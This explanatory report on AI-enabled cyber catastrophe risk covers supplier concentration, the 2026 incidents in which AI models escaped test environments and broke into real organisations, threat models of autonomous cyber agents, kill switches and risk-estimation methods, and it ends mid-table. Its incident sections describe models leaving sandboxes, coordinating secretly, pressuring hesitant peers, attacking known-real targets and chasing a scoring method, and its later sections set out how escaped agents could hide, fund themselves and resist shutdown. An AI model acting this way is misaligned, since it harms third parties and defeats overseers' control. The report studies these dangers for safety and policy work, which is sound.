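Dividing the market between two suppliers makes a total outage much rarer but doubles the frequency of outages that affect half the market. Individual firms gain nothing on average, so they have little reason to choose the less popular supplier for the good of the system. They benefit only if they can switch suppliers, which means paying to keep a second arrangement ready.

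Spreading risk across several suppliers loses most of its benefit if they share a hidden component. These components are hard to find because they may lie several contracts away. Computing's *Google Cloud outage takes Cloudflare with it* reported that Google Cloud's failure in June 2025 also disrupted Cloudflare, a company that helps keep other firms' websites running. A firm that used both companies would have found that one depended on the other. EU law requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these may miss dependencies further down the chain, such as free software components, and that some institutions are exempt.

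Using different providers can protect an organisation well when one of them fails. The Australian pension fund UniSuper kept copies of its data in two Google Cloud regions, which protected it against a fire or a power cut but not against an error in Google's handling of its account. A failure at Google in 2024 wiped out both copies. UniSuper recovered because it had also stored backups with another provider, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*.

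The British bank Monzo runs its main platform on about 3,000 services and has an emergency version, Monzo Stand-in, which runs on Google Cloud with just 18 systems and entirely different code (FStech's *Monzo customers hit by multi-hour outage*). A programming error in the main platform should not exist in Stand-in. Stand-in offers only basic services such as card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals. During one two-hour outage, it let some customers carry out basic tasks, but others had subscription payments fail (American Banker's *Two-hour outage hits Monzo banking services*).

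Buying from different manufacturers offers less protection if everyone installs the equipment in the same way. The French cybersecurity agency's alert about the refrigerator attacks soon covered products from the American company Copeland and its Italian brand Dixell as well as Danfoss. Chris St. Meyers, a director at the research group SentinelLABS, told Dark Reading that the main problem was the equipment's shared exposure to the internet rather than the dominance of one manufacturer. A supermarket chain that split its orders evenly between Danfoss and Copeland could still have lost food in both sets of stores.

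All the figures in the table also depend on the assumption that suppliers fail at random. That is reasonable for mistakes, since an error at Amazon doesn't make an error at Google more likely. But an attacker who knows that a bank can switch between two suppliers will try to disable both on the same day. The second supplier makes the attack more work, but it doesn't reduce the chance of losing both as much as it does for accidents. AI reduces the extra work, because an agent that has found a way into one system can start on the next with little added effort, though the attacker still has to stay hidden in both.

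## Could a catastrophe begin without anyone intending it?

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He had designed it to spread widely without drawing attention. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would block it by making their machines falsely report one, so he had it install another copy one time in seven anyway. This was far too often, and copies piled up until machines stopped working. Within a day the worm had infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of the internet, including some at military sites and medical research centres.

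The Morris worm did its damage because of one badly chosen number. An autonomous cyber agent makes thousands of choices that its operator never sees. In the summer of 2026, three AI companies disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests.

### The test incidents of 2026

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal hacking test called ExploitGym. The models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped from a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and searched for the test's answers.

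Hugging Face's report of July 27, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions by the attacker between July 9 and July 13, or almost three a minute for four and a half days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

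Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. If they had, the damage could have spread to any organisation that relied on those files.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, investigated it with its own AI tools, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and its staff connected the company's models to the attack a day later. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents getting forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not realise what it meant. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitoring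 with hindsight from the investigation.

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack did not help them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of these agents already had an answer that would have passed. They kept going because they had read online about a stricter scoring method that OpenAI was not using.

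The announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models broke into real systems at three organisations. The test environment belonged to Irregular, the outside testing company, and a misunderstanding between the two firms had left it connected to the internet, although the prompt stated that it wasn't. A developer who read only a sample of the runs could easily miss these six, which were about one in 23,500.

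The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of company data. It recognised that the system was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
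- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and doubts that the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

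Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers want. But in a later assessment, it wrote that its checks before release gave no warning of "misalignment of this severity".

On August 5, Meta disclosed a similar case. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that Irregular blamed the same fault in the test environment. One supplier's mistake therefore affected at least two AI companies. In a letter to Meta, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described an autonomous attack on a real target, while Irregular said the incident involved no escape or sophisticated technique. Both accounts can be right, because a model doesn't need much skill to do harm if nothing blocks its access.

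Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

The companies have since changed how they test. OpenAI locked away the research model that had driven most of the attack and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models in all training and testing that involves tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic planned to restart them with new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on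 security.

### How operators could lose control

These companies could end the attacks by stopping the tests, because the models still ran on computers that the companies or their contractors controlled. Some researchers worry about agents that nobody could switch off this way.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) expect governments to build the first dangerous MAICAs. Governments already coerce one another by threatening to attack power, fuel and water supplies, so they would design the agents to attack those targets. A small country might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government or cuts the country off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar think competition between states would push them to deploy agents before testing them properly.

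They then compare such an agent with an armed drone. An out-of-control drone runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software can copy itself. An agent with copies in many countries could replace any that defenders delete, and defenders could never be certain they had found the last one.

In March 2026, another group of researchers examined highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. They reserve the term for systems that can do the work of about ten experienced hackers over several months, with a budget of up to $1 million and no human supervision. They describe three ways to lose control of one.

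An AI agent's goals may differ from its operator's. For example, an agent that a military sends to disrupt an enemy network might spread into civilian systems and shut down hospitals. An enemy may also sabotage the agent by corrupting its training data or taking over the channel that carries its orders. Agents may interact in ways that none of their operators planned, as trading programs did in the 2010 stock-market "flash crash".

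The Hugging Face incident provides evidence for the first and third of these. The agents had separate tasks and no permission to communicate, but they set up a shared message board and began dividing the work. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The group still attacked Hugging Face, so a developer can't assume that a group of agents will be safe because many of its members behave well.

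### What would a self-sustaining agent need?

The HACCA researchers think that early agents would probably not survive for long if they escaped, because they couldn't pay for their own computing. To survive, an agent would need machines to run on, money, a way to coordinate its copies, and the ability to stay hidden and to adapt when defenders respond. The summer's incidents weren't designed to test for these capabilities, but they give some idea of how close current models are to having them.

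| What the agent needs | What happened in the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Machines of its own | Agents took over other companies' servers, but Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself out of its test |
| Coordination | OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after staff had wiped it, but they also got in one another's way |
| Money | Mythos 5 tried several ways to get funds for a phone number and failed |
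| Staying hidden | Hugging Face noticed within days, while two of the organisations that Claude models broke into never did |
| Adapting | Agents found new routes when old ones closed, but there is no report that any of them improved its underlying model |

Money and computing power look like the main obstacles. Mythos 5 got around the missing phone number by finding a free email service, but there is no free supply of the specialised chips a large model needs. An agent could steal computing time, as some criminals already do, but the owner would notice the charges by the next bill.

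After escaping, the agent would also have to keep pursuing its goal for months without drifting to another one, and resist its developer's attempts to regain control. The HACCA researchers think that even agents that managed this might end up as the "roaches of the internet", a nuisance kept at a stable level by constant policing. The danger would be much greater if agents could learn efficiently from experience and keep improving, or if a weak or hostile government sheltered their computers in return for money or stolen secrets. The researchers call these scenarios highly speculative.

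Dubber and Lazar respond to the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile. They argue that network traffic follows precise rules and is easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did their damage with no ability to adapt. But their scenario differs from an ordinary worm in how long the agent survives. Those two attacks show that fragile code can do great harm quickly, not that an agent could survive for months while people hunted for it.

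The other objection is that defenders would notice a large model copying itself. Dubber and Lazar point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that victims failed to notice in time, and suggest that an agent could put full copies on only a few powerful machines and small programs everywhere else. That is a good answer about copying, but running the full copies would mean using expensive chips for weeks, which is harder to hide than a single transfer.

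### Is 2028 to 2030 still a reasonable estimate?

The HACCA researchers estimated that such agents might become technically feasible between 2028 and 2030. Their rough target was a model that succeeds half the time at tasks that would take an expert a working month, or about 192 hours. They then extrapolated two trends in the length of task that models can complete, one in software engineering from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the other from AISI's cyber tests.

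In the METR trend, the best model of December 2025 could do tasks of 6 hours and 34 minutes. Reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings (192 ÷ 6.57 ≈ 29 ≈ 2^4.9), or about 34 months at seven months per doubling. The table repeats the calculation with AISI's newer results.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks of 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 7 months | Late 2028 |
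| Cyber tasks of 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
| The same cyber tasks, with AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 |
| Cyber tasks of 8 hours (Mythos Preview), April 2026 | 4.7 months | Early 2028 |

The later end of the range now looks too late for hacking skill. The last row might even be an underestimate, because Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what AISI's test could measure, and stronger models have followed.

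The date could also be later, because the calculation uses a 50 percent success rate and an intruder may get only one chance at some steps. The December 2025 model's limit was more than six hours at 50 percent reliability, but 55 minutes at 80 percent. Closing that gap would take another 2.8 doublings, or about 20 months, which would move the date in the first row from late 2028 to mid-2030.

A HACCA would also need every skill on the list, so it can't arrive until the slowest one develops. Models have barely improved at avoiding detection, and the trends don't measure their ability to earn money. An agent that can run a month-long attack with an operator's funding therefore seems plausible by 2028, while one that can support itself could take considerably longer. Military agents could become dangerous before then, since a government would provide the computers and the money.

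### From an intrusion to a nuclear crisis

Even a short-lived agent could cause a catastrophe if a nuclear power misreads what it is doing. Nuclear command depends on satellites and networks that increasingly use commercial software and also serve conventional forces. An agent sent to disrupt an ordinary military network could spread into a system that carries nuclear warnings or orders. During a crisis, the targeted country would see an intruder in its nuclear command system and might not be able to tell whether it was there for espionage, by accident or to prepare for a first strike.

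A Russian land-based missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States. In that time, American leaders would have to detect the launch, judge its purpose and decide whether to fire their own land-based missiles before the attack destroyed them. A government that thinks someone is disabling its warning systems may believe it has even less time.

The HACCA researchers give two reasons why autonomous agents would make such an accident more likely. States would carry out more operations against military systems, because each would need less preparation, and they would be less able to predict what an agent would do. The number of operations alone could matter a great deal. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disturbing a nuclear system by mistake, the annual chance of at least one such accident would be 1 percent with 100 operations a year and 39 percent with 5,000. Most of these accidents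 would not lead to war, but avoiding it would depend each time on somebody correctly interpreting what had happened.

Some writers fear a "cyber Sarajevo", named after the city where a small group of conspirators assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 and set off the First World War. They worry that a criminal gang, a badly supervised contractor or a runaway AI agent could draw great powers into a war none of them had planned.

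States' behaviour so far is evidence against this. Governments have spied on and occasionally sabotaged one another through computer networks for decades, and this has rarely led to serious escalation. NotPetya caused billions of dollars in losses, but no government treated it as a reason for war. The HACCA researchers attribute this restraint to how much states would lose in a war and to the hotlines and diplomatic channels that governments use to manage incidents. They expect these factors to keep restraining deliberate escalation even when states have autonomous agents.

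The record is less reassuring about an accident in a nuclear system. In 1914 governments had a month between the assassination and the first declaration of war, and they chose to escalate. The past few decades suggest that modern governments make better choices than that about cyber incidents when they have time. But there is no clear precedent for a government finding an unexplained intruder in its nuclear warning network and having only a few minutes to decide what to do.

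A hotline helps only if the government that answers knows what its agent has done. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. If a military were as slow to trace an attack to its own agent, its leaders might sincerely deny the attack while the agent was still carrying it out.

American commanders have judged the cyber threat to today's nuclear command system to be "fairly minimal", because much of the equipment is old and has few connections to other networks. That protection will weaken as the military modernises the system, unless it keeps the nuclear parts separate, which would make the system somewhat slower and less convenient to use.

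### Guardrails for states' own agents

Dubber and Lazar, like the HACCA researchers, doubt that an international ban on autonomous cyber agents would work. Cyber weapons are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and a state can't let inspectors examine them without revealing the software flaws they rely on. Dubber and Lazar add that a ban might make defenders complacent. They want governments to keep these agents away from proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to control them, and to prevent leaks like the one that supplied part of NotPetya's code.

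A narrower agreement may be more realistic. Nuclear-armed states have indicated that they want to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and they share an interest in keeping autonomous agents out of one another's nuclear command systems. This agreement would be just as hard to verify as a ban, but states would give up much less by complying.

The HACCA researchers propose that senior officials authorise every high-risk operation after reading a written risk assessment. They also want states to affirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure, civilians and nuclear command apply to autonomous agents. Governments could adopt both now, without new technology. But an agent can obey a limit on targets only if it recognises what it has reached. During Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 misjudged what it had reached, and Opus 4.7 judged correctly but attacked anyway.

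*Integrity checks* are meant to detect sabotage or drift while the agent is working. One proposal is to run a second AI system alongside the agent to watch it, test it from time to time, and look for unauthorised changes to its files and memory. AI companies have studied similar arrangements, but usually with a person reviewing suspicious cases, and an agent hiding in an enemy network would have no such reviewer. The second system would also have to resist persuasion by the first, since the Hugging Face agents overcame one another's objections.

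An operator would also need a reliable way to stop the agent. Security researchers halted the spread of the WannaCry malware in 2017 through a *kill switch* in its code, and someone shut down Mozi, a network of hijacked devices, in a similar way. Neither program could detect the switch and try to remove it. A military agent's switch would have to work on software built to avoid shutdown, and the enemy must not be able to find and use it. The HACCA researchers recommend that an agent shut itself down whenever something looks wrong, even if more missions fail as a result.

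Nobody has publicly shown that an on-board monitor or a kill switch works on a capable agent that is out of contact with its operator. The researchers describe many of these technical measures as immature or untested. A government could avoid part of the problem by running the model on its own computers and keeping people in contact with it, as the AI companies did when they stopped their tests. But the government would lose some stealth, because the agent's communications might expose the agent, which also could no longer act as a dead hand if the connection were lost.

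The researchers also recommend isolated test environments, but OpenAI's failed in real use. Officials would base their risk assessments on tests like these, so senior authorisation would be a weak guardrail if the tests missed the behaviour that mattered, as Anthropic's pre-release tests did.

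## How can the risk of an event that has never happened be measured?

People deciding whether to approve a cyber operation or release a new model want to know how likely a catastrophe is, but they have no past cases to count. The quickest substitute is to ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used a *Delphi study*, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. On average, specialists with relevant expertise gave a 21 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, or 12 percent if governments and organisations took pragmatic precautions.

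These figures are hard to use for cyber risk. The category also covers biological and autonomous weapons, and an event could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but those estimates were for much larger disasters, such as the deaths of 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues describe their own numbers as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies. Two experts who disagree also cannot find out why by comparing single percentages.

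Two methods from December 2025 break the question into parts that people can examine separately. One starts from catastrophes that have never happened, and the other from crimes common enough to be on record.

### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. They sort possible catastrophes into three classes: events that have happened, events that somebody has imagined, and events that nobody has imagined, which they label *solus Deus scit* ("God alone knows"). Somebody may imagine a new event, and it may later happen, but events cannot move back through the classes because the researchers assume that nobody forgets them.

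Their procedure moves events out of the unimagined class one at a time:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes a detailed story about one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real catastrophes and update their estimates for those.
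4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
5. It publishes the story and the new total.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

The most useful scenarios include at least one point at which somebody could have prevented the loss. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, that point is when a few power companies fail to report strange traffic. A regulator who reads the scenario can require companies to report such traffic, however likely underwriters think the blackout is.

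The writers and the underwriters work separately so that the underwriters can say when a frightening story is close to impossible. This protection fails if both groups are equally alarmed, and the inflated estimate that results is less accurate than one that ignored the story. Carpenter and colleagues show that such an estimate could push the total risk estimate past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology.

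One proposed model is an exercise that US insurers already carry out under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. In one hypothetical attack, a car bomb spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta on a Tuesday morning in September 2023. The instructions specify the street corner, the wind direction and the districts downwind. Each insurer then estimates its losses from property damage, business interruption and medical claims by workers in the area.

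In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate what the attack would cost, but not how likely it is. They can calculate the cost from their records of the buildings and workers they cover, but nobody has comparable records of how often terrorists carry out such attacks. The exercise is therefore a good precedent for estimating losses but a weak one for estimating probabilities.

### Adding up imagined events

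The simplest version of the mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss from catastrophes up to time *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. In a *compound Poisson process*, catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate λ (lambda), regardless of what has happened before, and the size of a loss does not depend on its timing or on the other losses. The average total loss is then λ × m × t, where *m* is the average loss per catastrophe.

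An analyst who relies only on the historical record estimates λ, the annual rate of catastrophes, by dividing the number of past catastrophes by the number of years observed. If there have been none, the estimate is zero. The usual measure of uncertainty about λ is the estimate divided by the number of years, so that is zero too. Together, these imply that a catastrophe is certain never to happen.

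Carpenter and colleagues add the imagined events:

expected yearly loss = (λ × m for observed events) + (the sum of λ × m for each imagined event)

An analyst who never writes scenarios will still have heard of some dangers. If π (pi) is the share of the imagined risk that this analyst includes anyway, the analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) times the imagined risk.

Suppose that no catastrophe has happened yet, and that writers have imagined three. The rates and losses below are made up.

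| Loss if it happens | Rate per year | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% | $0.1 billion | 9.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.2% | $0.2 billion | 2.0% |
| $1,000 billion | 0.05% | $0.5 billion | 0.5% |
| Any of the three | 1.25% | $0.8 billion | 12% |

The chance that at least one of the three events happens within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.0125 × 10), or about 12 percent. An estimate of the expected loss based only on the historical record is zero, and it would probably still be zero ten years later, because there is an 88 percent chance that none of the three happens in that time.

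The expected loss is $0.8 billion a year, but the loss is zero in almost 99 years out of 100 and at least $10 billion in the others. A government deciding how much help it might have to provide would learn more from the chance of a loss of $100 billion or more, which is about 2.5 percent over ten years, than from this average.

The rarest event accounts for more than 60 percent of the expected loss, and its rate is also the hardest to estimate. If the true rate is ten times higher than estimated, the total expected loss rises from $0.8 billion to $5.3 billion a year. If it is ten times lower, the total falls to $0.35 billion. The underwriters will not find out which is right, because an event with an annual rate of 0.05 percent happens once in 2,000 years on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that they average out to zero, which is generous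 when underwriters never learn the true rate.

The paper also assumes that the average loss is finite. If the tail index is below 1, as several studies of past cyber losses found, the expected loss depends mainly on the maximum loss that the underwriters assume.

### Nine attacks in four factors

The other method comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks. Its researchers object that developers' capability thresholds measure what a model can do rather than how much harm would follow. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they and their co-authors model nine kinds of attack. These range from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to a leading state's best team stealing weapons designs. For each one, they multiply four factors:

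yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Researchers first estimate the damage without AI. For experienced gangs that attack small companies with ransomware, they multiply 10 gangs × 200 attempts per gang a year × a 6.4 percent success rate × $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, which gives about $102 million a year. As a check, they calculate that each member of a ten-person gang would earn about $210,000 a year before costs, which they find plausible.

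The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step, because an attack works only if the attackers complete every necessary step, such as getting in, gaining wider access and encrypting the data. The researchers connect these steps and the other factors in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. Some arrows start from an AI model's results on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks. A user enters the hardest task the model can solve, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from the experts' estimates to produce a range for yearly damage.

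To find out how much AI changes each factor, the researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of the 50 combinations of ten factors and five levels of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

This took so much work that the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five security experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

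Seven of the nine scenarios showed *uplift*, meaning that the expected damage was higher when attackers used the AI models of late 2025. The estimates fell for the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the largest losses and lowered the average. The two decreases may therefore be due as much to the method as to any real effect of AI.

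No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios. A model can raise the total a good deal without transforming any one part of an attack, because modest increases multiply:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 ≈ 4

In the ransomware example, that would mean 15 gangs instead of 10, 300 attempts each instead of 200, a success rate of 9.6 percent instead of 6.4, and damage per successful attack of $0.96 million instead of $0.8 million. The yearly total would rise from $102 million to about $415 million. The higher success rate needs only a small improvement at each step of an attack. If an attack has ten equally hard steps, raising the chance of completing each one from 76 to 79 percent increases the overall chance from 6.4 to about 9.5 percent.

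Errors multiply in the same way. If the experts overestimate each of the four factors by half, the total is about five times too high. For ransomware attacks that use late-2025 AI against small companies, the simulated experts' estimates produced a 90 percent range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a roughly 200-fold difference. SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

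The researchers could compare human experts with simulated ones on only this scenario, one of nine. The two groups gave similar probabilities, differing by less than 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. With the human experts' estimates, the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times as large. If the human experts were right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. Simply raising them would be risky, though. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on AI-simulated panels, cites an earlier study in which simulated ratings correlated only moderately with people's and tended to be higher.

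### Outdated tests and shared blind spots

SaferAI's estimates for current AI assume a model that solves 55 percent of the Cybench tasks it attempts and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. The researchers already suspected that the second figure was out of date, and models have improved a great deal since then. They also modelled an AI that can solve every task in both sets, which raised the expected damage further in most scenarios. Once models solve every task, their scores can't reflect any further improvement, so the method can't be used to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

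Some of the tasks were a poor guide to how much AI helps attackers. The researchers had no suitable test of how well it helps a gang negotiate a ransom, so they used Cybench, partly because it includes cryptography puzzles.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) review such methods in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and report the results of a workshop for 22 experts. Several of them work at SaferAI, which means much of the criticism comes from people who want the approach to succeed. They write that benchmarks show whether a model has an ability, but not how often people would use it or how much harm would follow.

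They also explain why risk models are hard to test against past attacks. Estimates of the damage differ between sources, and incident records rarely show whether the attackers used AI. As AI becomes a normal part of hacking, researchers will also lose the AI-free attacks they need for comparison. They could still run experiments in which some participants have AI and others don't, but they can't recruit a state's best hackers to take part.

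*Dark Speculation* avoids benchmarks, but its underwriters still need some idea of what AI can do. SaferAI's human study took weeks or months for one scenario, while the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months. A slow panel could finish assessing a model after attackers have already moved to a newer one.

Consulting more experts helps only if they make different mistakes. In SaferAI's study, one person estimated a factor to be three times lower with AI than without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Averaging nine people's answers reduces the effect of errors like these, but not of an assumption that all nine share. Five characters played by one AI model probably share many assumptions.

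Carpenter and colleagues recommend varied teams of scenario writers, because people tend to imagine disasters that resemble the ones they know. They argue that even biased scenario writing is better than none if it produces new scenarios. This argument is convincing for finding dangers but less so for estimating total risk, because underwriters who all overestimate rare events can make the estimate less accurate with each scenario they add.

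### Events that come together

Both methods become less reliable when events they treat separately happen together. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related, and that most current models assume none are, which is "rarely justified".

Multiplying the averages of several risk factors understates the expected damage when the factors tend to rise together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI triples both the number of attempts and their success rate, and otherwise it changes neither. Each factor doubles on average, so multiplying the averages gives four times as much damage. But damage either rises ninefold or stays the same, so the true average is five times as much, (9 + 1)/2. SaferAI's researchers reduce this problem by drawing all the factors in a calculation from the same expert, which keeps one person's pessimistic estimates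 together.

*Dark Speculation*'s formula assumes that one catastrophe does not make another more likely, though the paper acknowledges that a newly discovered exploit can set off a series of attacks. If the events in the worked example came in bursts of five at the same average rate, the chance of seeing any in ten years would fall from 12 percent to about 2.5 percent. The expected loss would stay the same, but the country would go longer without a disaster and then have five at once. Those five would probably cost more than five separate ones, because the repairs would need the same engineers and spare parts at the same time.

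SaferAI's models are less suited to this because each one describes repeated attacks on individual victims. A flaw in a shared supplier that lets one gang into a thousand companies on the same night doesn't fit any of the nine. The researchers also asked for average damage rather than the chance of an extreme loss, and they suggest modelling the extremes separately in future work.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a different Bayesian network, which includes defences and estimates the chance that a threat crosses a set level of risk. The network can represent connections that simple multiplication leaves out, but if an outcome depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, somebody has to supply a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to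 each other.

### The events nobody has imagined

Neither method can measure the risk of an event that nobody has thought of. SaferAI's also has trouble with attacks that people have imagined but nobody has tried. The researchers give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The number of such attackers without AI is zero, and zero multiplied by any increase is still zero, so the experts would have to make up a number.

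*Dark Speculation* can include that attack once somebody writes the story, but the total still leaves out events nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. Unimagined events can only add to the total, but it is a minimum only if the underwriters have not overestimated the events they know about.

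Publishing the scenarios also makes them available to attackers, and the paper suggests that an AI system working against its operators might choose actions that people have not thought to look for. It therefore proposes keeping some scenarios secret, although underwriters and defenders could then learn less from one another.

### What the estimates are good for

Developers will have to produce such estimates whether or not the methods are ready. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from the makers of the most advanced models but does not define the term, and that experts have not agreed on its meaning.

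Building a model can be useful even before anyone trusts the result, because it exposes assumptions and missing evidence. Suppose one expert expects $100 million of ransomware damage a year and another expects $400 million. If they break their estimates into SaferAI's four factors, they may find that they disagree only about the success rate, which researchers can study. The model can also show the step at which most attacks fail, and therefore where better AI or a better defence would make the most difference. SaferAI's researchers consider their results suitable for this sort of comparison.

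Rough numbers can also settle some choices about spending. In the worked example, suppose a government can afford only one of two measures that cost the same. One halves the rate of the $1,000 billion event and saves $0.25 billion a year on average. The other prevents the $10 billion event completely and saves $0.1 billion. The first measure saves more as long as the rate of the $1,000 billion event is above 0.02 percent a year, or once in 5,000 years. Underwriters who think the rate is between 0.03 and 0.3 percent can recommend the first measure without agreeing on a figure. If their range is 0.005 to 0.05 percent, they can't tell from the calculation which measure is better.

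A comparison like this undervalues general preparations, such as a hospital's paper records, because the table can't include events that nobody has imagined.

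## Why do experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is?

In the autumn of 2026, several prominent people in AI warned that a cyber catastrophe could come within about a year, and several prominent people in computer security told them they were worrying about the wrong thing. Hardly anyone on either side gave a probability, and much of the dispute is about what kind of disaster to expect and who would cause it.

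### The warnings of autumn 2026

The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He starts from the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's test and imagines a swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked devices under one controller) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no probability that such a swarm will exist or escape. News reports usually shortened this conditional warning to the claim that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

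After the attack on French supermarket refrigerators, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit, wrote on X that it was "plausible" that AI-based attacks would hit the power grid, finance, the internet or water within a year (quoted in Xataka's *Silicon Valley está abrazando el preparacionismo*). He expected something like the supermarket attack but worse, and advised households to prepare for two weeks of disruption. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* objects that he gave no evidence for the timing, and that someone who can hijack a refrigerator controller can't necessarily take over a power grid.

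Many AI insiders told Axios in October that they believed a major event would occur within 6 to 12 months, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of the Axios article. OpenAI replied that it runs exercises on such scenarios but does not treat them as inevitable. In November, the hedge fund Bridgewater said it was managing money assuming a one-in-three chance that an attack would damage the economy within a year, according to 72news.ru's *Состояние Хуанга выросло на 33 млрд долларов после возвращения в Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news summary.

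| Who | What they expect | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
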